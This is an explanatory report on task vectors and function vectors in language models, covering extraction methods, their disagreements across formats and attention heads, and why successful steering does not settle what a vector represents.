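# Task vectors and representation geometry in language models: what a rigorous definition would need to provide

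## What are task vectors, and what is said to be missing?

A task vector is a list of numbers that researchers copy out of a language model while it processes a few worked examples of a task. If they then insert those numbers into the same model as it processes a new question without examples, the model will often perform the task anyway. The idea dates from 2023 and belongs to interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. There are now many methods for extracting task vectors. Researchers want them mainly because they may show how a model represents the task it is performing, and because they require less computation than a long prompt full of examples. Researchers still disagree about what a task vector is, beyond whatever a given method produces.

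### From prompt to prediction

Given the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a capable language model continues with "light". The two worked examples are enough for it to produce an opposite, without any instruction to do so or any change to its weights (the numbers fixed by training). This is called in-context learning. Without the examples, "dark →" could just as well be a request for a translation, a synonym or the word in capitals.

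The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, so every token, including the final arrow in the prompt, has a hidden state at each layer.

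Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the hidden state it receives rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any point, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Part of each layer's output comes from its attention heads, which take information from the hidden state of one token and add it to that of a later one. LLaMA 7B has 32 attention heads per layer. The rest of the layer, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately.

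Before the first layer, the hidden state at the prompt's final arrow is just the vector for an arrow, identical to those of the two earlier arrows. By later layers, attention heads have added information about "dark" and the pairs before it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at this position alone into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Any information from the examples that affects the answer must therefore reach the final arrow at some layer, and the search for task vectors began there.

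### The 2023 experiment

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning splits into two stages. Write S for the examples, x for the query ("dark") and T for the model. Their claim is that

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)).

Here A is a learning stage that compresses the examples S into a single vector θ = A(S) without using the query, and f then applies θ to the query without using the examples. Neither condition holds automatically, because attention heads at every layer can use both the examples and the query.

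To obtain θ, Hendel and colleagues gave the model the examples followed by a dummy query ("Plum" in their illustration) and an arrow, then recorded the hidden state at that last arrow after layer L. Had they used the real query, "dark", the lower layers could already have carried "dark" to the arrow, or even the answer "light", and the recorded vector might then have held the solution to one question instead of a rule. They also tried blocking the model's attention to the query, but this gave poor results.

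They then ran the model on a prompt containing only the real query and an arrow, "dark →", and overwrote the arrow's hidden state at layer L with θ. The remaining layers ran as usual. Since this second prompt contained no examples, the examples could affect the output only through θ. The researchers chose L by trying different layers and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on a development set. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in all the models, despite their different sizes.

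The tests covered seven models (LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion) and 18 tasks in four categories: algorithmic, translation, linguistic and factual knowledge. Every answer was a single token. With the inserted vector, the models kept on average around 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor vector, they reached only 10–20%. Results varied considerably around these averages, as some of the scores for LLaMA 13B show.

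| Task | Query alone | Query and task vector | Query and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| First item of a list | 77% | 100% | 100% |

On antonyms, the task of the "dark →" prompt, the vector helps the model nearly as much as the examples do. On the next-letter task it works slightly better than the examples, and on the previous-letter task both work badly. The list task is weak evidence either way, because the model mostly gets it right without either.

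Hendel and colleagues also generated 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, varying the examples and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. In a two-dimensional plot, each task formed its own cluster, with tasks of the same category near one another. In another test, the researchers gave the model examples of one task while inserting the vector of another. When the examples called for the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With two other conflicting pairs, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. So the model mainly followed the vector even when it could attend to conflicting examples.

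The third test converted θ directly into token probabilities, as if it were a last-layer hidden state. For the country-to-capital task in LLaMA 13B, the top tokens included "capital", "cities" and "Paris", which seem to describe the task. In Pythia 12B, the same procedure gave "the", "in", "a" and a string of single letters. The Pythia vector also worked, though less well, raising accuracy on capitals from 19% to 58%, compared with 82% when the model was given examples. Evidently a vector can help a model perform a task even when the top tokens don't reveal what the task is.

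The effect also appears in newer and larger models. Han and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found that models up to Gemma-2 27B and Llama-3.1 70B also encode different tasks in separable hidden states. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, repeated the Hendel procedure on newer models with eight examples per task. In Qwen3-8B, the vector reached 95% on converting text to uppercase, compared with 100% for the full prompt; 49% on translation, compared with 69%; and 9% on reversing a sequence, compared with 67%. Hendel and colleagues had warned that they had studied simple tasks, that harder ones might need more than one vector, and that they could not say how the model forms or uses the vector.

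*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) used "task vector" earlier to mean the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning (further training on one task) and its original weights. Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the name for a vector of hidden-state values, and this report uses the term only in their sense.

### What "geometry" means for hidden states

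A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A model's representation geometry consists of the distances and angles between its hidden states, any lines or planes (subspaces) that sets of them lie on, and the shapes they form together. The clusters that Hendel and colleagues found are an example of this geometry.

Much of the interest in geometry comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions, or linear subspaces, in hidden-state space. An early form concerned word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "king" from the one for "queen" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman", which suggests a direction for gender. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers have meant at least three things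 by the hypothesis. On the subspace reading, the differences between all such pairs lie along a common line. On the measurement reading, a linear formula applied to the hidden state gives the probability that the concept takes a certain value, for instance that the output will be in French. On the intervention reading, adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone, so that English output turns into French with the same meaning.

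In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For example, several language models place the days of the week around a circle. The weak form is nearly unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a specified model, location in that model, feature and dataset. Angles also depend on the choice of inner product (a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number), and Park and colleagues show that training does not single one out.

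In the 2023 experiment, Hendel and colleagues overwrote the whole hidden state at the arrow. This could succeed whether the model encodes the task along a line, around a circle or in some shape with no simple description, so the experiment does not establish that a task is one more concept with the task vector as its direction. Many later methods instead add a vector to the existing hidden state. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, write the operation as h + v, where h is the hidden state for the query alone and v is the task vector. Adding v comes much closer than overwriting to presupposing the intervention reading of the linear hypothesis.

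### The complaint

Yan, Yang and Zhong argue in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (May 2026, revised November 2026) that this whole line of work lacks rigorous foundations. They propose their own definition, based on the process that generates the training data, so they have an incentive to find fault with existing ones. But researchers with other proposals have made parts of the same complaint. The complaint concerns what task vectors mean, whether the methods that use them are valid, and how they connect to representation geometry. Answering one of these questions would not automatically answer the others.

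Researchers define task vectors by how they are extracted, which leaves unclear what the vectors are. Hendel and colleagues define a task vector as the hidden state at the last arrow in the prompt, after layer L, with a dummy query in place. Strictly speaking, a hidden state from another position or layer is a different object. Kwon and colleagues observe that existing methods "vary widely in where and how" they extract the vector, and that accuracy on the task is the only established criterion for comparing them. The best-known alternative, the function vector, is the sum of the outputs of selected attention heads. Yan and colleagues hold that such competing notions have led to contradictory results, but *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors and task vectors capture similar information. If each procedure defines its own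 object, two procedures can disagree without either being wrong, and even when they agree, it remains unclear what both have found.

Validity concerns when the methods apply. According to Yan and colleagues, analyses of task vectors depend on the particular model, and researchers rarely check whether the conditions for using them hold. This criticism is somewhat harsh on Hendel and colleagues, who tested seven models and varied both the examples and the dummy query. But their procedure does have this weakness, because it returns a vector for any prompt, even one whose word pairs have nothing in common. Only a low score afterwards suggests a problem, and the procedure doesn't specify how low is too low. For the previous-letter task in Pythia 12B, accuracy rose from zero to 24% with the vector, compared with 42% with examples. The procedure can't determine whether the model has a task vector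 for previous letters and uses it poorly, or has none and the transplant carried over some partial cue.

Yan and colleagues say that no framework links task vectors to the overall arrangement of hidden states. They write that existing work does not explain how the training data shape that arrangement, or what arrangement allows a model to handle a task outside its training data. For example, vectors for linguistic tasks clustered together in the 2023 results, but Hendel and colleagues' account did not predict this or address whether a model trained on different text would show the same pattern. Dong, Jiang and colleagues had made a similar point a year earlier in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), writing that how task vectors emerge, function and encode task information "remains poorly understood".

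## Do different extraction methods find the same vector?

Different extraction methods usually don't find the same vector, if "the same vector" means the same list of numbers. Two methods can select mostly different attention heads in one model, and a single method can return almost perpendicular vectors for one task when the prompts change from open questions to multiple choice. Yet the vectors often have similar effects on the model's output. A model may therefore have several representations of a task, or it may have a single representation that each method extracts mixed with something else.

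### The main procedures

Hendel and colleagues copied the whole hidden state at a prompt's final arrow. Around the same time, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the task from everything else in that hidden state. They first averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average to a prompt without examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To improve on this result, they looked for the attention heads that transmit information about the task.

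Let a_j(p) be what head j adds to the hidden state of the last token in prompt p. For each task t, Todd and colleagues averaged this output over a set P_t of prompts with worked examples, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly:

ā_j(t) = (1/|P_t|) Σ a_j(p), summed over the prompts p in P_t.

Next they shuffled the answers, so that a prompt might read "hot → down, up → cold, dark →" and no longer contain a rule. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt p̃, replaced the output of head j with its average ā_j(t), and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer y:

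CIE_j(p̃) = P(y | p̃, with a_j set to ā_j(t)) − P(y | p̃).

This is the head's causal indirect effect. The approach comes from causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a given intermediate step. Averaging over shuffled prompts and over all tasks gives the average indirect effect (AIE). The heads with the highest AIE form a set A, which has 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

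v_t = Σ ā_j(t), summed over the heads j in A.

Todd and colleagues add v_t to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model. Over six tasks, this raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. Adding the averaged hidden state instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

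In-context vectors, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, are instead computed from pairs of texts (x_i, y_i), where y_i shows the desired behavior and x_i does not. According to *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), the vector is either the average of the differences h(y_i) − h(x_i) between the texts' hidden states or the principal direction of those differences. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a simpler, related method, subtracting the average hidden state without examples from the average with them.

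| Method | Vector | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector (Hendel) | h at the final arrow of one prompt with a dummy query | Overwrites h at one layer |
| Function vector | Σ ā_j(t) over the heads in A | Added at one layer |
| In-context vector | Average or principal direction of h(y_i) − h(x_i) | Added at every layer and token |
| Mean difference | Average h with examples − average h without | Added at one layer |

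### What the choices presuppose

Taking the vector from the last token assumes that the model has gathered information about the task there. Taking it from one layer also assumes that at some depth the model has worked out the task but not yet the answer, and that depth differs between methods. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on finding the negating word in a sentence. Function vectors worked well in middle layers and task vectors in late ones. One cause they suggest is how the vectors are inserted, rather than what they contain. A task vector overwrites the hidden state, so it can undo what earlier layers have computed, which adding a function vector at a late layer cannot do.

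Function vectors sum the outputs of a few attention heads, which assumes that a few heads are enough to represent the task. In Llama 2-Chat 7B, Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors did better than in-context vectors on antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalization. But on turning negative reviews into positive ones, function vectors lowered the success rate from 24% to 15%, while in-context vectors raised it to 87%, though their text was repetitive and sometimes broken. Function vectors did badly on the tasks where even the top 20 heads had little causal effect, so those tasks may not depend on a small set of heads. The relevant heads can also vary by task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* selected heads separately for each task, but its function vectors did not work in Gemma 3 models without examples in the prompt.

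Averaging over prompts treats the differences between them as noise. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) instead computes a separate function vector for every prompt. Kwon and colleagues let the vector depend on the query as well. They use regression to find a matrix W that predicts, from a query's hidden state h(x), how worked examples would change that state. The vector is then v(x) = W h(x), so a task corresponds to a matrix that gives a different vector for each query. Their method beat earlier ones by 9.2% on average over eight classification benchmarks and five models, so using one vector per task may reduce accuracy.

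Any method that subtracts one hidden state from another also depends on the comparison text. For capitalization, Brumley and colleagues first built in-context vectors from contrast pairs in the style of Liu and colleagues. Accuracy was 26%, compared with 29% for the unmodified model. When they instead paired each correct answer with a random string, accuracy rose to 67%.

### The same task in different formats

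In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether a task keeps its function vector when the prompt format changes. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They ran 50 prompts per combination, 1,050 in total, through Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

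The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Function vectors extracted from open questions were nearly perpendicular to those extracted from multiple-choice questions for the same concept. Within one question type, the average cosine in Llama 3.1 70B was 0.90, regardless of concept. An antonym vector from a multiple-choice prompt is therefore much closer to a plural vector from another multiple-choice prompt than to an antonym vector from an open question.

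Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent the concept regardless of format. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scores well if these cosines tend to be higher for pairs that share a concept than for pairs that don't. They call the sum of the best-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. Its average cosine within a question type was 0.55, so it retains some information about format, but much less than the function vector.

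The two kinds of vector come from different heads. In all four models, the top five heads by causal effect and the top five by concept score did not overlap, and the top 20 lists shared between zero and four heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 lists shared 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance, so the separation is clearest among the highest-ranked heads.

The causal test might favor format-specific heads, because it normally takes a head's average output from one format and tests it in the same format. To check, the researchers moved outputs between formats in Llama 3.1 70B. In each of the six combinations, between one and four of the five usual function-vector heads ranked among the top heads again, and none of the top concept-vector heads did. The size of the effect depended on the direction of the transfer. With outputs from multiple-choice prompts, the best head raised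 the probability of the right answer to open English questions by 0.23 on average. In the opposite direction, the best head's effect was 0.02.

Finally, they tested both vectors on prompts with three examples of one concept, then two of English-to-French translation, then a query. Without intervention, the model tends to continue with the translation. For the query "salty", it gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French word and 2% to the antonym "sweet". Adding antonym vectors to Llama 3.1 70B raised the probabilities of the following tokens the most, in percentage points.

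| Format used for extraction | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (starts of French words for "sweet") | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

Across the concepts, function vectors had larger effects when the extraction format matched the test format, and concept vectors had more consistent effects when it did not. But concept vectors had almost no effect in prompts without examples. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrates, but apparently cannot induce one on their own. By the test that Hendel and colleagues used, a concept vector would hardly count as a task vector, even though it tracks the task better than the function vector does. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that theories of in-context learning should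 replace the single vector for a function f with a(f, φ), which also depends on the format φ.

### The same task with different heads

A method without causal tests also picks different heads. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, first estimate what each head does on average in a large body of text. They record how much attention each type of token pays to each other type, and what information the head typically takes from tokens of that type. This "mean field" predicts the head's typical output at, say, a colon. If the worked examples have the form "hot: cold", the vector for head j is

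r_j(t) = average output of head j at the final colon, over prompts for task t − predicted output of head j at a colon.

They add up the r_j vectors from the ten heads where r_j is longest. Unlike causal mediation, this needs no shuffled prompts and only one model run per prompt.

In Gemma-2-2B, the causal and mean-field methods shared only two or three of their ten heads, depending on the task. The causal heads were in layers 12 to 15, and the mean-field heads were mainly in layers 6 to 9. In GPT-J, the two methods shared four to seven of their ten heads and worked equally well. Adler and colleagues also combined each selection of heads with each way of building the vector. The table gives the accuracy in Gemma-2-2B on prompts without examples.

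| Task | Causal heads, raw sum | Causal heads, deviation | Mean-field heads, raw sum | Mean-field heads, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

For antonyms, the causal heads and the mean-field heads barely overlap, yet each set yields a vector that works about 80% of the time. For capitals, only the causal heads work, and for French, the mean-field heads work much better. So neither selection method finds all the heads that can carry a task. The baseline also matters a lot. The predicted output at a colon does not depend on the task, so for a given set of heads, switching from the raw sum to the deviation from that prediction subtracts the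 same vector for every task. With the causal heads, this subtraction alone raised past-tense accuracy from 47% to 87%.

Extracting a vector from instructions gives a third selection of heads. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) adapted the function-vector procedure to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", which specifies the same task as a list of countries and capitals. Across about 50 datasets, the resulting vectors raised accuracy without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Of the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples, seven coincided in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. This overlap is small, but greater than chance, which would give fewer than one.

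Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a common representation that their method missed.

### How often the vectors work

Most of these experiments used only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tense, capital cities and translation to and from English. For each model and task, they compared accuracy with the vector to accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows the number of model-task pairs in which accuracy with the vector exceeded a given share of the five-example accuracy.

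| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

"Best settings" means the best result from a search over the layer, the number of heads (2 to 1,024) and a multiplier for the vector's length (0.5 to 64). Picking the best of so many scores inflates the method's results, yet a quarter of the pairings still did not reach 50%. But the search raised the share of pairings above 90% from 20% to 52%. Many failures under the default settings therefore reflect the procedure rather than the absence of a usable vector.

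Some results count against the idea that a few heads carry each task. In Mistral 7B, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, which is half the heads in the model. Using that many heads is hardly more selective than copying the whole hidden state. Translation from English into other languages also needed more heads than the other tasks.

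After post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, function vectors worked better on average and task vectors worked worse. If both methods measured the same thing equally well, we would expect them to improve or decline together. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture, including the number of layers and heads, but found no clear pattern.

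### Several objects, or one measured badly?

Vectors for simple word tasks transfer well when the prompt changes only a little. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on 20 other templates with different prefixes and separators, and the function vector raised its average accuracy from 6% to 40%. They also inserted the antonym vector into ordinary sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means". This raised the share of completions with the right antonym from less than 3% to 46–68%. Nadaf found that vectors for plurals, antonyms and the past tense lose less than ten percentage points when moved between templates in Llama 3.1 8B.

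Some vectors also transfer between languages. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted a vector from translations out of English into one language, and it improved the ranking of correct translations into several others. The vectors for different target languages also shared most of their top heads. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar transfer for recognizing emotions. Similarly, in Opiełka and colleagues' mixed prompts, vectors from Spanish questions promoted French words almost as much as vectors from French questions did, so both kinds of vector seem to contain a general signal for "foreign language".

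Extracted vectors work less well on tasks that need more than a simple word mapping. Yanaka and Yamamoto asked models which part of a sentence a negation applies to. Function vectors and task vectors both reached only 0–50% accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly when given examples. When two methods fail on the same task, the model may have no compact representation of it.

Changing the format or the baseline shifts the vector systematically, and using more prompts of the same kind would not remove that shift. Random variation between prompts is a poor explanation for the disagreements because it should average out as researchers use more prompts. Adler and colleagues also found that their selection of heads was already fairly stable with 20 examples, as seven to ten of the ten heads stayed the same when they changed the sample.

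Systematic shifts are compatible with a shared representation. Suppose that every function vector is the sum of a format part and a concept part, that the parts for different formats and concepts are all perpendicular to each other, and that the format part makes up 90% of the squared length. Two concepts in the same format then have a cosine of 0.9. One concept in two formats has a cosine of 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, even though both vectors contain the same concept part. This is roughly the pattern that Opiełka and colleagues found.

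One argument is that a shared concept should be visible as a consistent direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, three attention heads ranked in the top ten for every format, but even their outputs were nearly perpendicular between open questions and multiple choice. A large component specific to each format could also hide a shared direction in these outputs. A better test would be to subtract each format's average vector and compare what remains. The French antonym vector does behave like the sum of a French part and an antonym part, since it promoted words that were both French and antonyms.

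Similar effects, however, are weak evidence for a shared representation. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) used seven types of prompt to build vectors for changing a model's behavior. The vectors often pointed in different directions, yet no prompt type was clearly better than the rest. The extracted vector also may not be the best one for the task. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studied models that process images and text. It trained the extracted vector further while leaving the model unchanged, and the vector then outperformed worked examples in the prompt. After this training, however, the vector no longer measures what the examples had produced in the model.

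For antonyms, plurals and the past tense, it seems more likely that the vectors from different methods share a component, mixed with effects of format and baseline. The small overlap between the attention heads used for instructions and those used for examples suggests partly separate mechanisms.

### Estimators and prompt distributions

Statisticians distinguish an estimator, which is a procedure applied to data, from the quantity it is meant to estimate. Work on task vectors has many estimators and no agreed quantity. Several of them do fit a common form:

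v_t = E[C(p)], with p drawn from D_t, − E[C(p)], with p drawn from B.

Here E is the average, C(p) is the chosen part of the model's internal state on prompt p, D_t is a distribution of prompts for task t, and B is a distribution of baseline prompts. For a function vector, C is the summed output of the heads in A, and there is no second term. For a mean difference, C is the hidden state, and B consists of prompts without examples. Hendel and colleagues use a single prompt from D_t and no baseline.

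A definition would have to specify C, D_t and B, and justify them by something other than the accuracy they produce. It would have to specify whether D_t includes multiple-choice questions, other languages and instructions as versions of the same task. If it does, the definition must either isolate the part of the vector that stays constant across formats or make the vector a function of the format, as a(f, φ) does. Researchers commonly keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. This also needs a justification, because it gives each model its own D_t, and two models' vectors for "the same task" may differ only because the prompts did.

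The definition would also need a standard for judging estimators. Kwon and colleagues propose one: a good vector should reproduce the probabilities that the model gives when it has examples. They measure the gap as

d = E[KL(P_examples ‖ P_vector)],

averaged over queries, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In tests of four extraction methods on two models, a smaller gap went with higher accuracy. This is a stricter standard than accuracy, and it needs no correct answers to compare with. But it still does not pick out one vector. In a sentiment task with two possible labels, the two probabilities must add up to one, so each query constrains the vector by a single number, while a vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. Very different vectors could meet the standard equally well, and the definition would have to say whether they count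 as the same task vector.

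## Why does successful steering not settle what a vector represents?

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden state, or replacing the state with that vector, to change the output. Success shows that the later layers respond to the vector, but not that the model itself uses it to encode the task. Many other vectors may have the same effect, and the inserted vector may change the output through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

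### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose that a model's hidden states consist of three numbers and that its later layers use only the first two. Adding v = (1, 0, 0) or v′ = (1, 0, 5) to a hidden state then produces exactly the same output. Yet the cosine between them is

cos(v, v′) = 1 / (1 × √26) ≈ 0.20,

which corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees. The vector (1, 0, −5) also has the same effect, and it points almost directly away from v′, with a cosine of −0.92. No experiment that records only outputs can tell these three vectors apart.

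The directions that have no effect on the later layers form the null space, which in this example is the third axis. Adding any vector from the null space to a steering vector leaves the steering vector's effect unchanged, so the vector is not statistically identifiable, meaning that outputs alone do not determine it uniquely.

The third number in the hidden state may still carry information about the task. Suppose that worked examples of antonyms shift the hidden state by (1, 0, 5) on average. A researcher who subtracts average hidden states will extract this shift, v′, and can recognize the task most easily from the third number. But only the change in the first number affects the model's answer. Whether the model encodes the task as (1, 0, 5) or (1, 0, 0) depends on what "encodes" means, and steering experiments cannot settle that.

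### The non-identifiability theorem

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for real models. They start from a linear approximation to the effect of a small change in the hidden state:

o(x, v, α) ≈ o(x) + α J(x) v.

Here o is the model's list of logits (the scores it converts into token probabilities), x is the prompt and α is the strength of steering. J(x), the Jacobian, is a matrix of the rates at which each logit changes with each number in the hidden state. If J(x)v₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that are not multiples of it, and that being able to inspect and change the hidden states at one layer does not remove this ambiguity.

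The proof assumes that the model's functions are differentiable almost everywhere, that different values of the trait produce distinguishable hidden states, and that steering can affect at least some outputs. These assumptions don't guarantee that the Jacobian J(x) has a nonzero null space. J(x) has one row for each token in the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands, and only a few thousand columns, so it can easily be the case that every direction affects the output. J(x) also varies with the prompt, so v₀ would have to lie in the null space for every prompt, which the proof assumes without justification.

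Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that language models respond appreciably to only a few directions. But their evidence measures how hidden states vary, not how models respond to changes in them. At three depths, they counted 57 to 63 directions of appreciable variation in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions, and 116 to 139 in a Qwen model with 2,048. Steering along a direction in which hidden states vary little could still have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not proved that the directions in which hidden states vary are the same as those to which models respond. The theorem is therefore best read as a conditional claim that outputs cannot identify the vector if all prompts share a null space.

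### Tests on two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v, the average difference between hidden states on 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random perpendicular vector v⊥ to v and used text classifiers to compare the outputs under v and v + v⊥ on 100 new prompts.

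With ten random vectors per trait, the classifier scores changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the conventional cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible effect. With 50 random vectors, the average change was slightly over the cutoff for sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama, at 0.24 to 0.29. In another test, on prompts like those used for extraction, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

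Their logit measurements look quite different. The table shows how far v moved the logits and how much further they moved when the researchers added a perpendicular vector of the same length.

| Trait | Qwen, v | Qwen, adding v⊥ | Llama, v | Llama, adding v⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 44 | 41 | 119 | 64 |
| Sentiment | 68 | 63 | 88 | 62 |
| Truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 206 | 121 |
| Politeness | 53 | 53 | 117 | 99 |
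| Agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 120 | 85 |

The perpendicular vector changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering did, so it was not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits even more. But replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one, so a larger shift is unsurprising. A random direction among thousands probably has little to do with formality, and it can change many logits without making the text more or less formal. The experiments therefore show that a trait score does not identify the vector, but they leave open whether the full output distribution does.

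Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the principal direction of variation in the same hidden states. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the classifier scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. The similar scores are striking only where both vectors have a substantial effect, since two vectors with no effect would also score alike. Nadaf cites a more dramatic case from 2024, in which Goldman-Wetzler and Turner reported more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made the model write code.

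Venkatesh and Kurapath do not dispute that steering works, and describe the limitation as "representational, not functional". An engineer who wants more formal text can use any of the equivalent vectors. The problem arises when a researcher measures the angle between a formality vector and a politeness vector and treats it as a fact about how the model relates the two traits.

### Creating a route that the model does not use

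Steering can also succeed through a mechanism that plays no part in the model's normal behavior. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for subspace patching, which changes the model's internal values along one direction only. Let a and b be the values in some part of the model on prompts A and B, and let u be a direction of length one. The researcher runs prompt B but gives the component along u the value it had on prompt A:

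b_patched = b + (u·a − u·b) u.

Suppose A is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and B is "The Colosseum is in". If patching changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that does not by itself show that u encodes the landmark's location.

Consider again three numbers of which the rest of the model uses only the first two. This time they belong to a single feed-forward layer, and a = (1, 0, 2) while b = (1, 0, 0). The third number distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second would change the answer if it were not zero, but it is zero on both prompts. The model must therefore carry the location through some other component. Patching along u = (0, 1, 1)/√2 gives

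b_patched = (1, 0, 0) + √2 × (0, 1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1, 1).

The second number is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and the answer changes. The direction u passes the test because it combines an inert direction that correlates with the location and a dormant one that can affect the output, though neither is how the model encodes the location.

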